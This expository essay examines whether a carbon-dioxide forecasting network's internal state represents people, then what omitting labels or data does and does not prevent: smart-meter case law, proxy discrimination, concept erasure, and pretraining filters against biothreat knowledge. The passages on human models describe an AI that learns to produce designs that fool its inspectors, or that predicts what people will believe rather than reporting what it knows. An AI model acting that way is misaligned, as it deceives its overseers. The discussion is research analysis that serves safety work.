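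But no network with only these sensors can pass that test with the canister. If somebody opens and closes the valve at the times when people usually come and go, and the street readings are also typical, the whole record can match that of a working day. A network whose activity depends only on the readings must then have the same activity in both cases. We could say that its internal quantity represents a source of gas, or that it represents people and is wrong in this case. We can't decide between these descriptions by collecting more readings, because the choice depends on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

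### "Person or stove"

The simplest argument that the quantity represents people has three premises:

1. An internal state carries information about whatever reliably causes it to change.
2. A state represents whatever it carries information about.
3. People entering the office reliably raise this quantity.

These premises imply that the quantity represents people, but a stove also raises it, so they equally imply that it represents "person or stove". A high value in an empty office with the stove on would then be correct. The same would apply to anything else that raised the quantity, so it could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor made it prominent in the 1980s. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise argues that information alone can't determine what a state represents, because a representation must be able to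 misrepresent.

Fred Dretske proposed that only the learning period should determine what a quantity represents. If no stove was ever on during training, the quantity carried information about people, and a stove that raises it later causes an error. Fodor objected that a stove would have raised the quantity during training if there had been one, so the quantity never distinguished people from stoves. In the office, people were the only sources of carbon dioxide during training, so the learning period fits "person" and "source of carbon dioxide" equally well.

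Fodor's solution was to ask which causal link depends on the other. A state means "person" if stoves can trigger it only because people can, and not the other way round. The forecaster's quantity seems to fail this test, because a stove would still raise it if people stopped exhaling carbon dioxide. Both links depend on the gas, which suggests that the quantity represents sources of carbon dioxide.

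### Staying correlated in more environments

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) defines an internal variable $X$ as a symbol for an external variable $x$ in a set of environments $E$ if knowing $X$ allows one to predict $x$ well within $E$. Armstrong uses this definition instead of looking for a single correct answer because people who deny that a device understands something usually describe a situation in which the device gets it wrong. Listing the environments where the correlation holds and where it fails therefore captures much of the disagreement.

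Armstrong argues that if all the cats in a training set are black and all the dogs are white, it is meaningless to ask whether the network's output stands for "cat" or "black". The question has an answer only once somebody shows the network a white cat or a black dog.

Mutual information, one of the measures he suggests, makes the idea precise. Suppose an office is occupied half the time and the internal quantity is either on or off. If people are the only source of gas, the quantity gives one bit of information about whether anyone is there, the maximum possible. If the same network is used in staff kitchens, where a stove is on half the time whether or not anyone is there, the quantity is on three-quarters of the time and gives only 0.31 bits about people. It still gives 0.81 bits about whether there is any source of gas, which is again the maximum possible. "Person" and "source of gas"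 are therefore equally good names for the quantity in the office, but "source of gas" is much better in the kitchens.

In *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019), Armstrong applies the definition to systems for detecting a human intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm goes off when opening the door breaks a circuit, so it misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and it goes off if the wind opens the door. It tracks the circuit better than it tracks people. A heat camera works in more situations, though a bear might set it off. A human guard is harder to fool than either. No system is right in every environment, so Armstrong treats grounding as a matter of degree.

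Like the door alarm, the air-quality forecaster has only one way to detect people. It detects the people in the office through the gas, so the gas will always match its internal quantity at least as well as they do. A guard, by contrast, can detect an intruder by sight, by sound or by a broken lock, so no single step between the intruder and the guard, such as a pattern of light on the eye, matches the guard's judgement as well as the intruder does.

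Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, asks what a symbol is grounded as, and in what contexts, rather than whether it is grounded. He also describes an ambiguity that wider testing may not remove. If an agent has seen only white rabbits, its word for them may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the agent separately believes that all rabbits are white. In either case, the agent would behave the same way in every situation it has met. Similarly, a forecasting model could have a quantity that represents people, or it could have one that represents gas sources and a rule that those sources are active during office hours.

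The main objection is that this definition describes what an observer can predict from a system, not what the system itself has. In Armstrong's example, an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer can combine the two feelings into a variable called "cold" that predicts the temperature, even though the agent has no such variable. A quantity that meets Armstrong's standard can therefore be decoded in many environments, but the network may not use it. A reader of the 2018 post objected that the definition starts with variables somebody has already picked out, whereas people know what a cup is from using one before they have a word for it.

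Whether the quantity represents people also depends on which environments count. A builder who installs the forecaster only in offices without stoves can fairly call the quantity "people". *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no judgement with an audit against several criteria, such as whether the mechanism is inside the system and whether the system learned it. Each result applies only to a stated context and a stated set of threats. The office quantity might pass for everyday use but fail if the threats include sabotage by a person with a canister.

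### What training selected the quantity for

Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the history of a state as well as its correlations. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up each word but finds only more words. Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could ever be about the world if the computer only has other symbols. Neural networks calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version the vector grounding problem. It asks whether a network's vectors can be about things in the world regardless of how people interpret them. In their account, three conditions matter:

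1. The state carries information about the thing through a chain of causes.
2. The system uses the state because it carries that information.
3. Selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying it, so that the state can perform this function well or badly.

A resemblance in structure isn't enough for representation, since almost any two collections of things can be mapped onto each other somehow. The forecaster meets the causal condition more directly than a language model does, because people physically change the air at the sensor. A language model is connected to most things only through what people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can be enough, since most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. Researchers could test whether the forecaster also meets the condition about use by intervening on its activity.

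The third condition is the difficult one. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that predicting the next piece of text gives a language model's states the right kind of function, because the only measure of success is whether the predicted text was correct. The forecaster's only measure of success is likewise whether it predicted the next reading correctly. If a stove is on in an empty office, a high value of the quantity produces an accurate forecast, so by that measure the high value is not an error.

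Data from more sensors wouldn't necessarily make a network's states refer to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything people perceive and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict these recordings. The network would have rich links between sights, sounds and movements, but they argue that these links alone would not be enough, because it would still only be predicting recordings.

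On one account, the missing function comes from later training with human feedback, in which people reward a language model for true statements. In the office, a manager could correct the system each time it reported people in an empty room, and a high value caused by the stove would then be an error. But these corrections are occupancy labels. The most direct way to make the quantity represent people, on this account, is to tell the network about people, and the quantity is then no longer an example of learning something that nobody labelled.

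An opponent can dispute this reading of the forecaster's training. Training kept the quantity because it improved the forecasts, and it improved them because people were coming and going. Described this way, training did select the quantity for tracking people. It is equally accurate to say that training selected it for tracking carbon dioxide emissions, and nothing in the network's history makes one description better than the other. This is a general objection to theories based on function, and the dispute about whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things has the same source.

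Harnad objects for a different reason in *Vector Grounding?*, his commentary on the paper. He argues that a language model's words mean something to its users, whose own words are grounded, but nothing to the model. Part of the disagreement is about what grounding should explain. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system could have grounded states without understanding anything. Even if they are right, then, a grounded quantity in the forecaster would not be the concept of a person.

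### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

All these arguments allow for a network whose concepts are quite unlike human ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that such networks should be unusual. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth divided it into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system; people use these summaries as their everyday concepts; and a wide variety of other learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

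Wentworth gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. Small uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until the details are unpredictable, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful. Similarly, someone predicting how a gearbox behaves needs only the angle of each gear, not the positions of its atoms. In the office, air currents soon erase any trace of who breathed out where. Only the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have added, and when they added it, can still be detected at a distant sensor.

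There is some evidence that different networks converge on similar representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2023 comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. Simple linear maps could translate between their internal representations, and the match was closer for larger models. Other work they review found that language models arrange colour words much as a standard map of perceived colours does. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola as related work. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

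This evidence comes from text that people wrote and photographs that they took, so the networks may share a structure that comes from what people find worth describing. A network trained on gas readings can't get structure from that source. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law also shows that convergence can fail even when a simple, general concept is available.

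*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners converge on the same concepts mainly because they are already alike, and that they need similar sensors, surroundings, size limits and goals to do so. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it observes the world. Different goals could also lead two small programs that can change the pixels on a six-by-six grid to divide it differently. One that scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white will probably divide the grid into a top and a bottom, while one that scores points for a black square in the middle with a white border will probably divide it into a middle and an edge.

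A defender of the hypothesis replied that it requires similar surroundings, but not similar sensors or goals. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, yet both became useful concepts once science was advanced enough. On this view, each environment offers a definite set of natural concepts. A very capable learner with varied tasks will need nearly all of them, while a narrower one may use only a few. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be less credible if capable learners with different goals didn't converge. But this reply also makes the hypothesis hard to test on today's small networks, since a concept could be missing because the network was too limited.

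The 2023 review *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* separates the claim that learners converge from Wentworth's mathematical account of what they converge on. In that account, natural concepts correspond to redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of the world. The review formalises proofs of several theoretical results but criticises the programme's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment.

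People in an office leave traces in sound, heat, door movements, electricity use and carbon dioxide. These traces have the people in common, so the redundancy hypothesis predicts fairly clearly that a network that received all of them would represent people as such. Several carbon dioxide sensors in the same room have only the gas and its sources in common. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect a network that receives only one kind of trace to represent people, even if "person" is a natural concept for anything that observes an office broadly.

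### What an air-only model could have

A network could learn from carbon dioxide readings that the office contains sources of gas that usually arrive at about nine, become fewer at midday, are gone by the evening and stay away at weekends. It could also learn that if several arrive early on a Monday, more will probably follow. It might learn that each source adds very roughly the same amount of gas, although seated adults vary enough to make the count imprecise. In a gym, it could learn that the sources emit more than they do in an office. This covers a good part of what a ventilation engineer means by an occupant, and a network that used it to forecast carbon dioxide levels would have more than a list of past readings.

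The same network would have no information about bodies, since nothing in the readings indicates that the sources have faces or hands, or that they walk in through the door. Talking slightly increases the amount of gas that people exhale, but the readings don't record what they say, and a quiet argument may look the same as a quiet lunch. Somebody who loves the work, somebody who hates it and a valve on a timer can all produce the same curve. The network could predict that a source will stay until six without being able to represent a deadline or a wish to go home.

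## What removing labels or data does and does not prevent

People often leave information out of a system's data to keep the system from learning it, but the system may still infer it from the data that remain. Utilities don't record who is at home, lenders delete the column for race, and some AI developers remove documents about dangerous biology before training a language model. An office forecasting model that never receives a headcount, for example, may estimate one from carbon dioxide readings. Whether an omission works depends largely on how closely the remaining data determine the missing information, and on whether training rewards the system for recovering it.

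### Electricity meters and the law on inferences

Electricity readings can reveal whether anybody is at home, even though the meter doesn't record it. In an empty house, the refrigerator and the devices on standby use power in a regular pattern, and people disturb it. Suppose the empty house averages 200 watts, or 0.05 kilowatt-hours every fifteen minutes. Boiling water for six minutes in a 1.5-kilowatt kettle uses another 0.15 kilowatt-hours, which makes that quarter-hour's reading four times the usual one. In a monthly total of a few hundred kilowatt-hours, the same increase would be too small to notice. A timer could also switch on a kettle, but a whole morning of irregular jumps is hard to explain without a person. PresenceSense needed only a rough timetable to start inferring students' presence from the power use of their cubicles.

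In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered whether a government may collect frequent electricity readings from homes. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility. Its new meters took a reading every fifteen minutes, the city stored the data for up to three years, and residents couldn't opt out. A residents' group alleged that the readings showed when people were at home, asleep or eating. The case never reached a trial, so the judges assumed these allegations were true.

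The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting readings of residents' power use was a search, even though nobody at the utility watches the residents and its staff would have to infer anything about their habits from the readings. The court relied on a 2001 Supreme Court case in which police had measured the heat coming from a house and concluded that someone inside was growing marijuana under lamps. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that learning something by inference can't be a search.

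The judges nevertheless found Naperville's search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data, nobody entered a home, and the city had promised not to give the readings to the police without a warrant or court order. The meters also helped the utility restore power after outages and reduce its costs. But the judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often, which would reveal more, or if the police could get them more easily. The ruling doesn't restrict private companies, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover them.

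EU law gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data, including data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to facts a reader can only deduce. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The declarations didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but they named the person's spouse or partner. A reader could often work out the person's orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data.

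The Court has since followed this approach. In 2024 it held in case C-21/23 that orders placed with an online pharmacy are health data, even though a customer may be buying the medicine for someone else. Whether someone is at home isn't specially protected information, but other things inferred from a meter might be. The Seventh Circuit mentions that a respirator draws power differently from a refrigerator or a television, so readings that reveal a respirator could count as health data in Europe. It is less clear how far the rule applies when a model could make a sensitive inference but nobody has used it to do so.

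Reducing the detail of the data removes some inferences and leaves others. In the small office from the earlier example, each person raises the settled concentration by 360 ppm. If somebody replaces the ten-minute readings with one daily average, and the day starts and ends at the same concentration, the room equation gives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{G}{Q}\,\bar{n} = 360\,\bar{n}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average excess over outdoor air and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of people over 24 hours. One person who works for eight hours raises the daily average by 120 ppm. The average hides when that person arrived and left, but it still shows whether they came to work.

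### Deleting a protected attribute

The law forbids certain kinds of discrimination based on protected attributes, such as race or sex. Deleting a protected attribute from the training data doesn't delete its proxies. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, A and B. Eighty per cent of group A live in the north of a city, and 80 per cent of group B live in the south. In the past, the lender approved 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, wherever they lived.

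The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict its past decisions from the applicant's district. Four in five northern applicants belong to group A, so the approval rate in the north was

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

and in the south it was 0.56. The model learns these two numbers. Its average prediction is 70.4 per cent for group A and 59.6 per cent for group B. The district had no influence on the old decisions, and it is useful to the model only because it stands in for the group.

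More proxies make the problem worse. The table shows the effect if each proxy matches the group 80 per cent of the time, as the district does, and the proxies are independent within each group.

| What the model receives | Gap between the groups' average predictions |
|---|---|
| The group itself | 30 points |
| No group and no proxies | 0 points |
| One proxy | 10.8 points |
| Two proxies | 15.9 points |
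| Five proxies | 24.3 points |

The effect on applicants can be even larger. If the lender uses the district model and approves everyone with a prediction above 65 per cent, it accepts every applicant from the north and rejects every applicant from the south. It then approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. This 60-point gap is twice the gap in the decisions the model learned from.

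The result depends on the training target as well as the proxies. If the lender had previously approved 65 per cent of each group, an applicant's district would still reveal a good deal about their group, but it would not help predict approval, so training would not lead the model to rely on it.

Deleting the proxies too is often impractical, because they may be spread throughout the data. In the chest X-rays that revealed patients' recorded race, for example, there was no obvious part of the image to remove. Deleting the group column also makes discrimination harder to detect, because the lender can't measure the gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each one.

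### Erasing a concept from a network's activity

Another approach, concept erasure, changes the network's internal activity instead of the data, so that a linear probe can no longer recover a chosen quantity. An early method, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until new probes fail. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a formula that achieves the same result in one step and changes the activity as little as possible.

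LEACE comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $z$ be the concept, for example whether an office is occupied, and let $h'$ be the activity after erasure. LEACE makes the average activity the same for every value of $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h' \mid z] = \mathbb{E}[h']$$

Now take any linear readout $w \cdot h' + b$ and any convex loss $L$, which means one that curves upwards, as squared error does. For such a loss, giving varied answers costs at least as much on average as always giving their average, so

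$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot h' + b,\; z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h'] + b,\; z)\big]$$

The readout on the right gives the same answer every time. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

The information can remain even when the guarantee holds. Suppose that after erasure one unit is always 0 when the office is empty, and is equally often −1 and +1 when it is occupied. Its average is 0 in both cases, so it meets the condition, but squaring its value reveals occupancy perfectly. Later layers of a neural network can easily compute an equivalent. If the office is occupied half the time, even a rule that reports "occupied" whenever the unit exceeds 0.5 is right 75 per cent of the time, because the guarantee covers convex losses and not accuracy.

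Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed in 2023 that a linear classifier can also recover an erased concept if it chooses among three or more answers. In the example, a classifier could give its three answers the scores $-h$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $h$, where $h$ is the unit's value, and choose the highest. It would then choose the second answer exactly when the office is empty. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, erasure does prevent recovery by a later classifier with only two answers.

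Erasure can also make a model worse at its task. If an engineer erases the headcount from the forecaster's last hidden layer, any forecast that is a weighted sum of that layer's activity will be uncorrelated with the headcount. Real carbon dioxide levels are correlated with it, so the forecast gets worse. Erasure also requires examples labelled with the concept, so the engineer has to collect headcounts first.

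### Systems that don't model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) question whether advanced AI systems should learn about people at all, and recommend more work on systems that don't model human preferences or thinking. Their main argument uses the example of an AI that designs a city's transport network, which people inspect before building it. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to the inspectors without being good.

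A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and inspectors approve every good design. If the system knows nothing about people, perhaps 5 per cent of its bad designs also look good, so an approved design is good 69 per cent of the time. If it has learned to please inspectors and 60 per cent of its bad designs look good, the figure falls to 16 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare learning to please inspectors to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. They acknowledge that a weaker version of the problem remains even when a system has no model of people, because engineers who keep revising it until its designs pass inspection are also selecting for designs that fool them.

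They also worry that a programming error could do more harm in a system built around human values than in one that solves abstract puzzles. A system with an accurate model of people already has most of what it needs to manipulate them, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally.

But they concede that avoiding human models is hard. A transport network is for people, so it is hard to describe the task without describing its users. More abstract tasks also "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A collection of puzzles, for instance, contains clues about the people who wrote them.

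In Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, one of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI that he reviewed in 2020, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. One objection is that even the format and range of the problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology. Another is that a different developer could soon build a system without these restrictions.

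In 2021, Paul Christiano considered withholding information about people from a machine-learning system. A system rewarded for answers that people believe are correct might learn to predict what they will believe instead of reporting the information it has, and knowing less about people would make that prediction harder. Christiano doubted that this would be enough, because the system could still learn how people think from the objects they make, and how they understand the world from the training answers.

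In a conversation in 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether human oversight is compatible with avoiding human models. Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. A system for physics needs to know little about them, while one for marketing needs to know a lot, whoever provides the feedback. They agreed that it also matters what people give feedback on. Judging only whether an answer to a physics problem is correct reveals little about the people giving feedback, but if they also judge the reasoning, the system has to learn what people consider good reasoning. Shah suggested, with a number he said he had made up, that this might increase the information about people tenfold in physics, but by only about 1 per cent in marketing.

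Withholding information about people may reduce the risk of manipulation but make it harder to catch a system that reasons in undesirable ways. Garrabrant thought the risk of manipulation had received too little attention. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and doubted that a plan with very little human modelling would succeed. Neither had experimental evidence on which risk is larger.

The same leakage can be useful. Shah and colleagues showed in 2019 that a robot can infer some of people's preferences from the state in which they have left their surroundings. If somebody has walked past a vase 20 times, and a careless person would break it one time in ten, a careless person would have left it intact with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. A robot that started with even odds that the person cares about the vase should now be 89 per cent sure that they do. It can then avoid breaking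 the vase without being told to. The experiments used small simulated worlds, and the robot already knew how its surroundings worked, so it could calculate which preferences would have led to the state it found.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

Language models learn from human-written text, which is full of information about people. Technical facts about a particular pathogen appear in far fewer documents, so they are easier to exclude. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with questions on related but harmless facts.

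The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. In its full form, it sent any document containing at least two of these terms to a small classifier, which checked whether the document was about the unwanted subject. A stricter form skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the documents for the main stage of training. The full filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

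| Test | Unfiltered model | Model with the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, all four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the biology questions, so the filtered model did about as well as guessing when it couldn't compare the answers. Its higher score with all four answers shown may reflect general test-taking skill. Choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set of questions, although O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

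The filtered models also resisted learning the excluded material later, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. That is over ten times as much as models whose unwanted knowledge had been suppressed only after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not much training in absolute terms, and that collecting suitable text may be harder for an attacker than the training itself.

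A more basic limit of filtering is that the filter removed certain facts but not the models' ability to understand them. When the experimenters put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model with access to a search engine might therefore recover much of what it lacks.

Filtering also works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. This hypothesis would explain why filtering can keep a model from learning a laboratory fact but not from learning to insult people.

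#### What the remaining text still teaches

A document that passes a filter can still contain some material on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. They also compared hiding those tokens with leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them. Visible tokens could still help the model learn about the subject from context. This concern is related to how models in *Connecting the Dots* identified a city from distances.

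Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Larger models may well be better at reconstructing what was missing, but the larger unfiltered models they are compared with also learn more from the medical text.

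In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty is wide, from 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, the figure was 99 per cent. So the filtered models still learned something about viral proteins from the remaining data, presumably because all proteins share much of their chemistry. The protection was also reversible, since a modest amount of further training on viral proteins restored the lost performance.

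Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to suppress what filtering leaves behind. They filtered out medical documents, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, undoing the combination took over 20 times as much further training on medical text as undoing the filter alone. The combination also damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than the filter alone did.

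*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that safe data can still support an excluded task, and that the tamper resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models may not come only from the missing information.

### When leaving something out works

The table compares these cases by what the remaining data reveal and by what training rewards.

| Missing information | How far the remaining data determine it | Whether training rewards recovering it |
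|---|---|---|
| Headcount, for a network that forecasts carbon dioxide an hour ahead | Closely in a known room with steady ventilation | Yes |
| Headcount, for a network trained on the inspector's verdict about the present air | Just as closely | No |
| An applicant's group, when past decisions depended on it | More closely with each added proxy | Yes |
| Human psychology, for a system trained on physics problems | Weakly | A little, and more if people judge its reasoning |
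| Specific facts from filtered biology documents | Weakly, unless stray passages remain | Rarely, once those documents are gone |

If the data determine something the labels don't name, but training doesn't reward recovering it, a particular model may never represent it. Anyone else with the same data can still train another model that does. The inspector's network might not represent the headcount even while the building's owner estimates it from the same readings. Privacy therefore depends more on who can use the data, and for what, than on what a company's current model has learned.

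If the data don't determine a piece of information, no model can recover it from them, whatever its size or training objective. This protection is more reliable than removing labels, but it lasts only until somebody adds more data. For example, a search engine can supply a fact that was filtered out of the training data, and a meter reading can show whether the carbon dioxide in a kitchen came from a person or a stove.

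Before relying on an omission, the people responsible can train the best model they can to predict the omitted information from the remaining data. They need true values for a sample of cases, so a lender has to ask some applicants which group they belong to, and a building manager has to count people for a few weeks. The omission offers little protection if the model succeeds, and even if it fails, a better model or another source of data might still make the prediction possible.
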